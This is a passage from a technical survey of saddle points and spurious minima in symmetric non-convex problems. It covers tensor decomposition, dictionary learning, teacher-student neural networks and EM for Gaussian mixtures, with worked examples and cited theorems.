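In two dimensions, the path has an explicit formula. If the squared coordinates start at 0.505 and 0.495, their difference reaches 0.99 at time 1.64. If the initial difference is a hundred times smaller, that happens at time 2.79. For ten nearly tied coordinates with a gap of one in a million, the estimated time is about 17, or 1,700 steps of size 0.01.

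Şimşek, Bendjeddou and Hsu (2024), in *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, found the same dynamics in a neural network trained to correlate with a teacher network, whose k neurons have perpendicular weight vectors. Under their loss, each student neuron learns independently. If the activation is the fourth Hermite polynomial (x⁴ − 6x² + 3, up to scale) and the inputs are Gaussian, each student neuron minimises a constant minus the sum of fourth powers above. It therefore converges to the nearest teacher neuron, up to sign, or to a balanced average if several are exactly tied.

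In that setting k can be much smaller than the input dimension d, which adds a different source of delay. Every weight vector perpendicular to all k teacher neurons is also a critical point, and the Hessian there is zero. A random start in high dimension lies close to this region because each xᵢ is only about 1/√d in size. The relative growth rate 4xᵢ² is then of order 1/d, so finding the teacher's directions takes a time of order d. Şimşek and colleagues proved that a time of order d is both necessary and sufficient when k is much smaller than d. They also proved that the time falls to order √d if the lowest power in the loss is three and to order log d if it is two.

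Each run finds one component. We can find the others by subtracting it and running again, or by running from more random starts, each equally likely to find any of the k components. With ten components, the probability that 50 independent starts miss at least one is at most about 5%.

### A guarantee for noisy gradient descent

Real gradient descent takes finite steps with noisy gradients, so a proof has to cover the points near the saddles as well as the saddles themselves. Ge and colleagues provide this in their Theorem 39. They prove that the only local minima are ±aᵢ, and that every point on the sphere meets at least one of these conditions:

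- The gradient along the sphere has size at least ε.
- The Hessian has an eigenvalue of −7/d or lower.
- The point is within δ of a local minimum, and the curvature is at least 3 in every direction throughout the ball of radius 2δ around that minimum.

The constants 7 and 3 are slightly weaker than the exact values at the critical points, 8 and 4, so that the bounds also hold in the regions around those points. The proof counts the coordinates that are not tiny. If there are p ≥ 2 of them and the gradient is small, their squares must all be close to 1/p. The curvature is then close to −8/p in a direction that increases the size of one of these coordinates and decreases that of another. If only one coordinate is not tiny, the point is near a solution.

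Ge and colleagues use this to prove that noisy gradient descent, with a projection back to the sphere after each step, gets close to a component in a number of steps that is polynomial in d. The theorem is much less informative about actual running times, because for d = 10 their choices give ε = 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ and δ = 2 × 10⁻⁷, values they didn't try to improve. The theorem also needs all d components, since having fewer creates the flat region described above.

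### Changing the tensor

The number of critical points is still exponential when the components aren't interchangeable. If they have different positive weights λᵢ, the objective is −Σλᵢxᵢ⁴. Reordering the coordinates then changes the objective, and only the sign flips remain as symmetries. Siu shows that there are still 3ᵈ − 1 critical points with the same indices, but the squares of their nonzero coordinates are now proportional to 1/λᵢ. With weights 2 and 1, for example, the saddle between the two components has squared coordinates 1/3 and 2/3. Every component is still a local minimum, but only the one with the largest weight is a global minimum. The others are technically spurious, but finding them is still useful for decomposing the tensor.

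Third-order tensors lose the sign symmetry instead, which removes most of the saddles but adds a spurious minimum. The objective −Σxᵢ³ has 2(2ᵈ − 1) critical points, or 2,046 for d = 10. Its minima are the d components and the spurious one, where every coordinate is −1/√d. Gradient flow reaches the spurious minimum only if all the coordinates start negative, which happens in one of 1,024 random starts for d = 10.

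A saddle can also become a minimum while the components remain fully interchangeable. Şimşek and colleagues consider k unit vectors in more than k dimensions, where every pair has the same dot product β ≥ 0. For fourth powers, they prove that the normalised average of all the vectors is a strict saddle if β < 2/(k + 2) and a local minimum if β > 2/(k + 2). The change comes at an angle of 60 degrees for two vectors and about 80 degrees, still close to perpendicular, for ten. Just past the threshold for ten vectors, the sum of fourth powers is about 0.63 at the average and slightly above 1 at each component, so the new minimum is spurious. In their simulations, gradient flow gets stuck at the average once the vectors are close enough together.

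### Dictionary learning with one active atom

Dictionary learning is the problem of finding a set of vectors, called atoms, such that each data vector is a combination of only a few atoms. In matrix form, this is Y = AX, where the columns of Y are the data vectors, the columns of A are the atoms, and X is mostly zeros. Reordering the atoms or flipping their signs, with matching changes to X, leaves Y unchanged.

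Zhang and colleagues study the simplest case, in which the m atoms are perpendicular and each data vector is a multiple of just one of them. A unit vector u is then an atom, up to sign, if it is perpendicular to all the data vectors except those built from that atom. Their method therefore looks for a u whose dot products with the data are as sparse as possible. In the coordinates of the atoms, with one data vector per atom, it minimises

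Σᵢ h(xᵢ), subject to Σᵢ xᵢ² = 1

where h is the Huber function, a smoothed absolute value. It equals z²/2 if |z| ≤ λ and λ|z| − λ²/2 otherwise.

If λ is below 1/√m, the critical points are exactly those of the tensor problem, with p coordinates equal to ±1/√p and the rest zero. The saddles are therefore balanced combinations of solutions, as in many of the larger problems that Zhang and colleagues survey. Saddles with larger p have higher objective values and more directions of negative curvature. *Finding the Sparsest Vectors in a Subspace*, a 2020 survey, concludes that any method able to escape saddles efficiently will find an atom from any starting point.

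The two objectives differ in how steeply they fall away from the saddles. A direct calculation for the Huber objective gives a curvature of −λ√p in the p − 1 symmetry-breaking directions. (Zhang and colleagues print λp instead of λ√p, but the number of negative eigenvalues is the same.) This negative curvature gets stronger as p grows, whereas in the tensor problem it weakens as −8/p. The choice of objective therefore determines how long a run stays near the critical points, even though symmetry fixes where they are.

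Zhang and colleagues argue that a run passing many saddles on its way down isn't delayed afresh at each one, because the directions of negative curvature at a high saddle flow into those at the saddles below. For example, suppose three coordinates in the tensor problem are almost tied and the smallest drops out first. The gap between the other two has been growing all the while, so when the run approaches their two-way saddle, they are already further from a tie than they were at the start.

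Other problems with discrete symmetry can have spurious local minima. Zhang and colleagues report them in short-and-sparse blind deconvolution, where a signal consists of copies of a short unknown pattern at a few unknown positions. Shifting the pattern one way and the positions the other way gives the same signal. Algorithms usually fix a window for the pattern, so a shifted pattern gets cut off at the edge and no longer fits exactly. The spurious minima appear near these truncated shifts. An algorithm can still solve the problem by finding one of these minima and then refining it into the exact pattern.

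### Realistic dictionaries

Real data vectors usually combine several atoms. Suppose that the atoms are perpendicular and that each coefficient is zero with probability 1 − θ and otherwise a standard Gaussian, independently of the rest. For a unit vector u, the average of (u·y)⁴ is then

3θ(1 − θ) Σᵢ (aᵢ·u)⁴ + 3θ²

Apart from the constants, this is T(u,u,u,u). With unlimited data, the average fourth power therefore has exactly the critical points in the table, however many atoms each data vector uses. The method fails only if θ = 1, when every coefficient is Gaussian and the data have the same distribution in all directions.

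Zhang and colleagues explain how to handle finite data and atoms that may not be perpendicular when the dictionary is complete, meaning it has as many atoms as dimensions. Multiplying the data Y by (YYᵀ)^(−1/2) makes the atoms nearly perpendicular. With enough data, the gradients and Hessians are then close to those of the population objective everywhere on the sphere, so the sampled objective has the same layout of minima and strict saddles.

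*Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I* (2015) proves a precise version for a smooth sparsity measure. With high probability, there are exactly 2n local minima for n atoms, one near each signed atom after this transformation of the data. Each atom can appear in almost half of the data vectors. But the required number of data vectors grows at least as fast as n⁹, and also as the eighth power of the dictionary's condition number, which measures how far the atoms are from perpendicular. *Simple Alternating Minimization Provably Solves Complete Dictionary Learning* (2022) gives a guarantee for a specific algorithm instead of the whole landscape.

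In practice, people often prefer overcomplete dictionaries, which have more atoms than dimensions and can describe the data with fewer atoms at a time. The atoms then can't all be perpendicular, so even the dot products of the data with a true atom aren't sparse, but they have a few large values among many small ones. Taking fourth powers emphasises the large values. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that, under technical assumptions, every local minimum is global and every saddle is strict for up to three times as many atoms as dimensions. Their 2020 survey lists as open questions how far this result extends and whether it holds for the more common methods that optimise A and X together.

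More recent work searches for all the atoms of a complete dictionary together. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) formulates this as maximising a sum of fourth powers over orthogonal matrices, following *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ⁴-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group* (2019). The 2019 paper conjectured that every local maximum of the noise-free objective Σqᵢⱼ⁴ is global. Jin (2026) proves this in *Local Maxima of the Entrywise ℓ₄ Norm on the Orthogonal Group*, and credits Nicolas Boumal with an earlier proof in a December 2024 blog post. The only local maxima are the matrices with a single ±1 in each row and column, which correspond to the true atoms in some order and with some signs. At every other critical point, Jin constructs a rotation along which the objective curves upward. This rotation can involve all the columns at once, because rotating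 two columns into each other isn't always enough.

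## Finding all tensor components at once

A method that finds one component at a time must subtract each one before looking for the next. Ge and colleagues note that the most popular methods instead find all the components by solving a single problem, which is often more robust to noise and modelling errors. The unknown is then an ordered list of d vectors, so there are 2ᵈ·d! equivalent solutions instead of 2d.

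### An objective that penalises overlap

Ge and colleagues propose minimising

Σ T(uᵢ,uᵢ,uⱼ,uⱼ) over all i ≠ j, subject to |uᵢ| = 1 for every i

Let Uᵢₖ = aₖ·uᵢ be the coordinate of uᵢ along component k. Then

T(uᵢ,uᵢ,uⱼ,uⱼ) = Σₖ Uᵢₖ²Uⱼₖ²

This is never negative, and it is zero only if no component appears in both vectors. If the whole objective is zero, no two of the d vectors contain the same component, and since there are only d components, each vector contains exactly one. Each vector has length 1, so it equals its component up to sign.

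The objective is also linear in T, so in independent component analysis one can compute an unbiased estimate of the gradient from each data vector in about d³ operations, without building the tensor's d⁴ entries.

Ge and colleagues prove that this objective has exactly 2ᵈ·d! local minima, all of them global, and that the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at every other critical point. As they do for a single component, they extend this result to nearby points, with bounds that shrink only polynomially as d grows. Noisy gradient descent therefore gets close to a full set of components in polynomial time.

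The proof calls a coordinate large if its size exceeds (10d)⁻⁶. If no two vectors share a large coordinate, each vector has exactly one, and the whole list is close to a solution. If two vectors do share one and the gradient is small, there are three cases:

- **They share at least two large coordinates.** Rotate each vector slightly within the plane of two shared coordinates. The overlap changes by roughly the product of the two rotations, so one choice of directions lowers it.
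- **They share one, and each has another of its own.** Rotate each vector between the shared coordinate and its own one. The same product argument applies.
- **One vector has only one large coordinate.** That vector is almost a component, and the other vector overlaps with it. The squared coordinates of all vectors except this other one add up to d − 1, spread over d components, so some component is less crowded than the shared one. Turning the other vector towards it lowers the objective.

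The proof's constants are very pessimistic. For d = 10, it guarantees negative curvature only of order 10⁻⁴⁹. At the most balanced critical points, where every Uᵢₖ is ±1/√d, the actual curvature reaches −8/d, or −0.8 for d = 10. These points have index (d − 1)², which for d = 10 is 81 out of 90 dimensions.

There are 2^(d²) such points. For d = 10, that is about 10³⁰, compared with 3.7 billion solutions. They are so numerous because the objective depends only on squared coordinates, so flipping the sign of any one coordinate leaves it unchanged. This gives the objective more symmetry than the decomposition problem requires.

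Other saddles are much closer to the solutions. Suppose all but two vectors are correct, and those two each contain equal amounts of the two remaining components. This is a saddle of index one with value 1, and there are d(d − 1) of them for every solution. Descending from such a saddle in opposite directions leads to different assignments of the two components.

### Two components in full

With d = 2, each vector is just an angle. Let u₁ be at angle α from the first component and u₂ at angle β. Each term of the objective is then

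cos²α·cos²β + sin²α·sin²β = (1 + cos 2α·cos 2β)/2

The pair appears twice in the sum, so the objective is 1 + cos 2α·cos 2β. Both angles wrap around, which makes the space of all pairs a torus. At a critical point,

sin 2α·cos 2β = 0 and cos 2α·sin 2β = 0

Either both sines are zero or both cosines are. If the sines are zero, both angles are multiples of 90 degrees, so each vector is a component up to sign. This gives 16 pairs. The eight pairs whose vectors match different components are the minima, with value 0, and the other eight, whose vectors match the same component, are maxima, with value 2.

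If the cosines are zero, both angles are odd multiples of 45 degrees. This gives 16 more critical points, all with value 1 and Hessian eigenvalues 4 and −4, so they are strict saddles. The number of minima minus saddles plus maxima is 8 − 16 + 8 = 0, as it must be on a torus. Since there must be at least one maximum, eight minima require at least nine saddles, and this objective has 16.

At eight of the saddles, the two vectors are equal or opposite. Moving the angles from α = β = 45° to 45° + t and 45° − t changes the objective to cos² 2t, which reaches zero at t = ±45°. These two end points are the two orderings of the components. At the other eight saddles, the vectors are already perpendicular, and rotating both by the same angle in the same direction lowers the objective. So even in this small example, only half of the saddles are merged points, counting opposite vectors as merged.

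### The same solutions with worse saddles

The most obvious objective is the reconstruction error, which is the squared difference between T and the tensor built from the vectors:

‖T − Σᵢ uᵢ⊗uᵢ⊗uᵢ⊗uᵢ‖², subject to |uᵢ| = 1

It is unchanged by the same reorderings and sign flips of the vectors, and its global minima are the same 2ᵈ·d! solutions. Ge and colleagues could not tell whether its saddles are all strict. With two components, a direct calculation shows that they are not. In terms of the angles, the reconstruction error is

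1 − cos 2(α + β)·cos 2(α − β) + 2cos⁴(α − β)

and its critical points compare with those of the overlap objective as follows:

| Position of the two vectors | Overlap objective | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| On different components | 8 minima, value 0 | 8 minima, value 0 |
| On the same component | 8 maxima, value 2 | 8 strict saddles, value 2 |
| At 45° to the components, equal or opposite | 8 strict saddles, value 1 | 8 maxima, value 4 |
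| At 45° to the components, perpendicular | 8 strict saddles, value 1 | 8 maxima, value 2 |
| At 22.5° on either side of one component, up to sign | Not critical | 16 non-strict saddles, value 1.5 |

The last row comes from a fixed subspace, the pairs in which u₂ is the mirror image of u₁ across the first component, so β = −α. Reflecting both vectors and then swapping them leaves such a pair unchanged, so the best mirrored pair is a critical point under either objective. That pair is at ±45 degrees for the overlap objective and ±22.5 degrees for the reconstruction error. At ±22.5 degrees, the Hessian of the reconstruction error has eigenvalues 8 and 0.

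To escape, a run has to break the mirror symmetry by turning both vectors in the same direction. Turning them 5 degrees from the ±45° pair lowers the overlap objective by 0.03. The same turn from the ±22.5° pair does not change the reconstruction error. The error falls only if the angle between the vectors also widens slightly, and the best widening lowers it by only 0.002. Near this saddle, the error has the same shape as the function x²y + y² from the first section, which decreases along a parabola but not along any straight line.

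The effect on running time is large. Suppose gradient flow starts near each saddle, with the pair turned 0.01 radians in the downhill direction. To leading order, the flow takes about 1 unit of time to leave the overlap objective's saddle and about 80 to leave the reconstruction error's saddle. With a turn of 0.001 radians, the times are about 2 and 8,000.

Ge and colleagues compared the objectives in simulations with a random orthogonal tensor and d = 10, choosing the step size separately for each objective. Runs on the overlap objective always converged within 10,000 iterations. Runs on the reconstruction error often improved little for long periods and didn't always converge within that limit. They suspected that saddles with little negative curvature were the cause.

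*Beyond Lazy Training for Over-parameterized Tensor Decomposition* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) instead cites this experiment as a case of gradient descent getting stuck at a bad local minimum. We can't tell from the error curves alone which explanation is right. With two components, though, the reconstruction error has no spurious minima, and its flat saddles are enough to stall a run.

Symmetry therefore fixes the number of copies of the solution, but not how hard the saddles are to escape. It doesn't fix the number of saddles either. One example is finding the best rank-one approximation to a symmetric n × n matrix. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025) proves that this problem generically has n critical points if the error is the usual sum of squares. Under some other ways of measuring the error, the problem has (3ⁿ − 1)/2 critical points for a whole range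 of diagonal matrices. For n = 10, that is 29,524 instead of 10.

### Families of critical points in every dimension

Classifying critical points is harder without the unit-length condition, because the vectors can also shrink, grow or vanish. Arjevani and Vinograd (2023), in *Symmetry & Critical Points for Symmetric Tensor Decomposition Problems*, study this version for third-order tensors, minimising

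‖Σᵢ wᵢ⊗wᵢ⊗wᵢ − Σᵢ eᵢ⊗eᵢ⊗eᵢ‖²

where e₁, …, e_d are the coordinate vectors. Flipping a vector's sign now changes its contribution, so there are d! solutions.

Arjevani and Vinograd write the vectors as the rows of a d × d matrix W. Reordering the rows reorders the vectors, and reordering the columns relabels the target's components. Neither changes the loss. If W is unchanged by all such reorderings, every entry has the same value ξ, and the gradient is zero when

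ξ⁵d³ = ξ²

So ξ is either 0 or 1/d. This gives two families of critical points, each with one member for every d.

Matrices with less symmetry have more free values, but the number of free values still doesn't grow with d. For example, if W stays the same whenever its rows and columns are reordered in the same way, it has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. The gradient condition then becomes two polynomial equations with d as a parameter.

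To solve such equations, Arjevani and Vinograd assume that each unknown behaves like A·d^τ when d is large. The terms with the highest power of d must cancel, so at least two terms must share that power, which leaves only a few possible values of τ. Repeating the argument gives the later terms of a Puiseux series, a power series that allows fractional exponents. The Hessian has the same symmetry as W, so its number of distinct eigenvalues doesn't grow with d either. The first few terms of the series are often enough to find the signs of the eigenvalues.

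Some of the critical points they found are:

| Arrangement of the vectors | Loss | Negative Hessian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| A solution | 0 | 0 |
| One vector zero, the others correct | 1 | 0 |
| Two vectors merged halfway between two components, the others correct | 3/2 | 2 |
| One component correct, the other vectors small and spread out | about d − 1 | about d² − 4d |
| All vectors equal to (1/d, …, 1/d) | d − 1/d | d(d − 1) |
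| All vectors zero | d | 0 |

The merged pair is a typical permutation saddle. Both vectors equal (½, ½) in the plane of the two components. Moving them apart to (½ + s, ½ − s) and (½ − s, ½ + s) gives a loss of 24(s² − ¼)², which is 3/2 at s = 0 and zero at s = ±½, where the vectors match the components in one order or the other. The loss also falls if both vectors turn towards the same component, but if they stay together, the other component remains missing and the loss can't fall below 1. The saddle is strict, but Arjevani and Vinograd warn that it may be hard to escape because almost all of its d² curvatures are positive or zero.

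Among the nonzero critical points in the table, a higher loss goes with more negative eigenvalues. Arjevani and Vinograd summarise this as

loss/d ≈ index/d²

and conjecture that something similar holds for other problems of this kind. It's a rough rule. For ten vectors all equal to (0.1, …, 0.1), the two sides are 0.99 and 0.90, but for the merged pair they are 0.15 and 0.02. If the pattern is general, it is good news for training, because a run with a high loss would have many ways down, and the difficult saddles would come late.

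### Third-order saddles

The point with one zero vector has no negative eigenvalues, but it isn't a minimum. If the zero vector becomes t times the missing component, the loss is

(1 − t³)² = 1 − 2t³ + t⁶

The first and second derivatives are zero at t = 0, so the descent appears only in the third derivative. At t = 0.1 the loss is still 0.998. A program that checks only slope and curvature could stop at t = 0 and report a decomposition with one component missing. Arjevani and Vinograd prove that the same happens with any number of missing components.

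These saddles come more from the way the model multiplies parameters than from permutation symmetry. A vector's contribution is cubic in its length, so a zero vector always has zero gradient and zero curvature. Adding a zero vector to any critical point of a smaller model therefore gives a critical point of the larger one. Unless the fit is perfect, that point must be a saddle, because replacing the zero vector with εv changes the loss by a multiple of ε³ when ε is small, and replacing v with −v reverses the sign.

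This argument also resolves an inconsistency in Arjevani and Vinograd's results for the cubic-Gaussian norm, a second way of measuring the error. This norm averages the squared difference between Σ(wᵢ·x)³ and Σxᵢ³ over Gaussian inputs x, as when training a small network with a cubic activation. The paper describes one family of critical points, with loss 6 + 18/d, as third-order saddles in one place and as spurious minima in another. These points are saddles because one of the vectors wᵢ is zero.

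The solutions are the same under both norms, but the curvature around them differs. Under the usual norm, the Hessian eigenvalues at a solution are 6 and 18 for every dimension d. Under the cubic-Gaussian norm, most are 36, but some grow like 18d. For large d, gradient descent needs a small step size for the steep directions and so makes slow progress in the others.

The evidence for true spurious minima in this problem is numerical. Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2021), in *Symmetry Breaking in Symmetric Tensor Decomposition*, ran gradient descent on third-order tensors with twelve components and reported spurious minima with a loss of ½. These points kept much of the target's symmetry. In one, nine of the twelve components were still interchangeable with each other, as were two of the other three. But a run that stalls at a third-order saddle can look the same as one that stalls at a minimum,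 so these results don't prove that the points are minima.

Flat saddles occur even when there is only one component and so nothing to reorder. *Landscape Analysis of Simultaneous Blind Deconvolution and Phase Retrieval* (2025) studies a tensor of the form x⊗x⊗h and finds that the only critical points are the global minima and non-strict saddles where h = 0 and x is perpendicular to its true value. At these saddles, as at the zero vector above, several factors have to change together before the loss falls.

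Other tensor models avoid the problem. *Strict-Saddle Landscapes and Multi-Rank Geometry in Low-Tubal-Rank Tensor Sensing* (2026) studies how to recover a tensor from indirect measurements by writing it as a product of two factors, much as in matrix factorisation. It proves that if the measurements distort the tensor little enough, every critical point that isn't a global minimum is a strict saddle. The guaranteed negative curvature is proportional to the squared distance from the nearest solution.

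### More components than the target needs

Adding a zero vector turns any spurious minimum of the third-order problem into a saddle, which suggests using more vectors than the target needs. Using extra vectors helps, but it doesn't remove every spurious minimum.

Wang and colleagues prove this for tensors of any order l ≥ 3. In their example, all m of the model's vectors coincide, so the model produces a single rank-one component. They choose the target so that moving any vector in a missing direction raises the error at second order. The point where the vectors coincide is then a spurious minimum, even though the model has enough vectors to fit the target perfectly.

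This spurious minimum, however, lies in a flat region that also contains a saddle. One vector can shrink to zero while another grows to compensate, which leaves the tensor and the error unchanged. The zero vector can then grow in a missing direction and lower the error.

The gradient does not drive movement along this flat region, so Wang and colleagues modify plain gradient descent. Their algorithm periodically replaces the smallest vector with a tiny random one. They also rescale the model so that each vector's contribution grows with the square of its length instead of the l-th power, which removes the high-order saddle at zero. For a target of rank r in d dimensions, they prove that the modified method needs on the order of r^(2.5l)·log d vectors to reach a fixed accuracy.

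The alternative is to use so many vectors that each one barely moves during training, which makes the problem nearly convex. For an lth-order tensor of dimension d, that takes at least on the order of d^(l−1) vectors. For fourth-order tensors, the modified method needs roughly r¹⁰ vectors and the alternative roughly d³, so the modified method needs fewer only if the rank r is very small compared with d.

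Perpendicular components need far fewer extra vectors. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) study a teacher network whose P neurons have perpendicular weights and different strengths. With Gaussian inputs, the student's squared error is a weighted sum of the errors in reconstructing tensors of different orders. Ren and colleagues prove that about P·log P student neurons are enough to find all the teacher's neurons if P is small enough compared with the input dimension. They too let each neuron's contribution grow with the square of its length.

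In this setting the components appear one at a time. A student neuron stays tiny for a long time, then turns towards a teacher neuron and grows quickly. The waiting time is inversely proportional to the teacher neuron's strength and also depends on the student's initial alignment. Once a student has learned a teacher neuron, training has subtracted that neuron's contribution from the error, so it no longer attracts the other students. Student neurons that aren't needed stay close to zero.

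Extra parameters can help even with a single component. In tensor PCA, the task is to recover one vector from a noisy tensor, and a random start has almost no overlap with that vector. *Near-Optimal Tensor PCA via Normalized Stochastic Gradient Ascent with Overparameterization* (2025) replaces the unknown vector with a matrix and reports that this gives the method a better start and helps it avoid getting trapped nearby.

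The benefit of extra components also depends on the size of the starting values. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) analyses gradient flow on the same kind of target as Arjevani and Vinograd, but with both the dimension p and the number of vectors H going to infinity. For symmetric fourth-order tensors, the different training regimes meet when H is of order p² and the starting weights are of order p^(−3/4). If the starting weights are much larger, the target is negligible next to the model's initial output, and the model shrinks towards zero for most of training. These results describe the average loss over time and don't classify the critical points.

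## Gaussian mixtures and clustering

Fitting two clusters to height data, the example from the first section, has the same kind of symmetry as tensor decomposition. This symmetry accounts for every critical point when there are two clusters of equal size, but with three or more clusters, the likelihood can also have bad local optima that come from the clusters' positions.

### The likelihood and the EM algorithm

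A mixture of k Gaussians has the density

p(x) = Σᵢ πᵢ φ(x − μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the centre of component i, the weights πᵢ are positive and add up to 1, and φ is the density of a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. Most of the theory fixes the variance in this way. If it were free, a component could shrink onto a single data point and make the likelihood infinite, a problem that Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, avoid by the same assumption.

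The log-likelihood is the average of log p(x) over the data, and fitting the mixture means choosing the centres that maximise it. With unlimited data, this average becomes the expectation L = E log p(X), which is highest at the true centres. If the weights are equal, reordering the centres doesn't change L, so k distinct true centres give k! equivalent optima.

We maximise L here, so the solutions are its peaks, and the way out of a saddle is a direction in which L curves upward. Multiplying L by −1 restores the minimisation convention of the earlier sections. The index of a critical point is then the number of positive eigenvalues of the Hessian of L, and a bad local maximum of L is a spurious minimum of −L.

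The standard fitting method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates two steps:

- In the E-step, compute how much of each data point x each component accounts for, wᵢ(x) = πᵢφ(x − μᵢ) / Σⱼ πⱼφ(x − μⱼ).
- In the M-step, move each centre to the average of the data, weighted by wᵢ(x).

EM never lowers the likelihood. Gradient EM moves each centre part of the way to its EM update, from μᵢ to μᵢ + αE[wᵢ(X)(X − μᵢ)], which is gradient ascent on L. Every fixed point of either method is a critical point of L. If two components start with the same centre and weight, both methods keep them equal, because the two components account for the same share of every data point.

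### Two clusters of equal size

Suppose that the data are one-dimensional and come in equal parts from two Gaussians with means θ and −θ and variance 1. We fit two components of equal weight with centres s + δ and s − δ, so that s is a common shift and δ is a split. Writing out the two densities and taking out their common factor gives the exact formula

L(s, δ) = L(0, 0) − s²/2 − δ²/2 + E log cosh(δ(X − s))

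For small z, log cosh z is about z²/2. The data have mean 0 and variance 1 + θ², so near the merged point s = δ = 0,

L(s, δ) ≈ L(0, 0) − s²/2 + θ²δ²/2

Shifting both centres in the same direction lowers the likelihood, while moving them apart raises it, so the merged point is a strict saddle of index one. Moving the centres apart helps because the merged model's variance of 1 is too small for the data, and moving each centre a distance δ in opposite directions increases that variance by δ².

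The escape curvature θ² approaches zero as the centres of the two clusters move together. If the height clusters are centred at 160 and 175 centimetres and each has a standard deviation of 7.5 centimetres, then θ = 1 and the curvature is 1. If the centres are 1.5 centimetres apart and the standard deviation is the same, then θ = 0.1 and the curvature is 0.01.

When θ is small, the next term in the expansion is −δ⁴/4. Along the split direction, L then rises by about θ⁴/4 from the saddle to its peaks at δ = ±θ. For θ = 0.1, this rise is 0.000025 per data point, so the two solutions are barely better than the merged point between them. At θ = 0, all three critical points coincide.

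EM slows down accordingly. Near the merged point, each step multiplies the split by 1 + θ², so the split takes three or four steps to grow tenfold at θ = 1 and about 230 steps at θ = 0.1.

### Which starting points lead where

Xu, Hsu and Maleki (2016), in *Global Analysis of Expectation Maximization for Mixtures of Two Gaussians*, proved that in any number of dimensions, if the true centres differ, L has exactly three critical points: the two orderings of the true centres and the merged point at their midpoint. With unlimited data, EM converges to one of the orderings unless the starting centres coincide or the line between them is perpendicular to the line between the true centres. In those cases, which have probability zero under a random start, it converges to the merged point.

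The theorem also identifies the pass between the two solutions. The exceptional starting points form a hyperplane, and from each of them EM climbs to the merged point without ever lowering the likelihood, so the merged point has the highest likelihood on the hyperplane. Any path from one ordering to the other has to cross the hyperplane, and the best place to cross is the merged point. In an earlier two-dimensional example, two points could lower the barrier to swapping places by going around each other, but that doesn't help here.

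More dimensions make the saddle flatter. If the true centres are the vectors θ and −θ and the split is a vector δ, the gain from splitting is (θ·δ)²/2 to second order, so only the component of δ along θ helps at this order. In the d − 1 perpendicular directions the curvature is zero, and L falls only with the fourth power of the split. The saddle is still strict, but for d > 1 it is degenerate, so the Morse count from the general argument doesn't apply directly.

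Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2016), in *Ten Steps of EM Suffice for Mixtures of Two Gaussians*, give an explicit speed for the case where the midpoint is known. In one dimension, if the current estimate of θ is λ > 0, each EM step multiplies the error by at most

exp(−min(λ, θ)²/2)

For θ = 1, EM started at infinity reaches about 1.17 after one step, and each later step removes at least 39% of the remaining error. Ten steps bring the error below 1%. For θ = 0.1, the guaranteed reduction near the solution is only about 0.5% per step. The bound is also weak near the saddle, where λ is small. In d dimensions, a random starting direction has only about 1/√d of its length along θ, but Daskalakis and colleagues describe a way to start EM that makes the number of steps grow only logarithmically with d.

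### From unlimited data to a sample

*The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (Mei, Bai and Montanari, 2016) shows that a large enough finite sample usually adds no local optima to this landscape. When the number of data points n exceeds a constant times d log d, the negative log-likelihood has, with high probability, exactly two local minima within a fixed distance of the merged point, and swapping the two labels turns one into the other. Each lies within about √(d log n / n) of the true centres. A trust-region method, which uses second derivatives to choose its steps, reaches one of them from any start in that region. In simulations with the true centres three standard deviations apart, plain gradient descent also reached only these two minima.

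The constants in this theorem depend on how far apart the clusters are, and the θ² calculation suggests why. In one dimension, the split curvature at the sample's merged point is the sample variance minus 1. For θ = 0.1 the true variance is 1.01, but the variance of a sample of 1,000 points is typically off by about 0.045. In about two samples out of five it is below 1, which makes the merged point a local maximum of the sample's likelihood instead of a saddle. Avoiding this reliably requires well over 1/θ⁴ = 10,000 points.

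### A bad optimum with three clusters

In 2007, Nathan Srebro asked whether all local optima of L are global for well-behaved mixtures. Jin and colleagues proved that the answer is no for every k ≥ 3, even when the weights are equal and the clusters are far apart.

Their example for k = 3 has true centres at −R, R and γR on a line, where γ is very large, so two clusters are fairly close together and the third is far away. A poor fit places one fitted centre at 0, between the two close clusters, and the other two at γR, but no small change improves it much. To reach the correct solution, one of the two centres at γR has to move to the close pair. Moving it away from the far cluster halves the model's density there. That cluster holds a third of the data, so the log-likelihood falls by (log 2)/3, or about 0.23, per data point, and nothing offsets this drop until the centre nears the close pair.

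Jin and colleagues prove this using a box around the bad fit, in which one fitted centre stays below γR/3 and the other two stay above 2γR/3. For large γ, the likelihood at the bad fit exceeds its highest value on the boundary of the box by about 0.23. The box therefore contains a local maximum, but no ordering of the true centres. The likelihood at that maximum is about R²/3 per data point below the best, and this gap grows without limit as R increases. For R = 10, it is about 33.

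The label symmetry only produces copies of this optimum. If we fix the weights of the fitted components at 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35, reordering the components is no longer a symmetry. The margin in the proof is still at least 0.22, so the bad optimum remains. The proof compares values within one box and doesn't use the equivalent boxes for the other orderings.

Breaking the symmetry can add suboptimal local optima. If two clusters have slightly unequal weights and we fix the model's weights at those values, only one ordering of the centres is a global optimum. The other ordering shifts a little and becomes a slightly worse local optimum.

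### How often EM gets stuck

Jin and colleagues studied how likely EM is to reach a bad optimum when its initial centres are k randomly chosen data points, a common way to start it. For every k ≥ 3, they constructed a mixture of well-separated clusters for which EM ends at a bad critical point with probability at least 1 − e^(−ck), where c > 0 doesn't depend on k.

In the construction for k = 2ᵐ, the clusters form two groups that are very far apart, each group consists of two much closer subgroups, and so on down to single clusters. Jin and colleagues prove that once each group has at least one fitted centre, EM can't move a centre from one group to the other, and the same holds for subgroups. So unless all the initial centres fall in the same group, EM can succeed only if exactly half fall in each, and the same condition applies within every group.

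If P(k) is the probability of a start from which EM might succeed, this argument gives

P(k) ≤ 2·2^(−k) + C(k, k/2)·2^(−k)·P(k/2)²

where C(k, k/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the k centres. Starting from P(1) = 1, the bound is about 8% for 8 clusters, 0.1% for 16 and two in ten million for 32. Restarting EM a few times helps with 8 clusters but is hopeless with 32.

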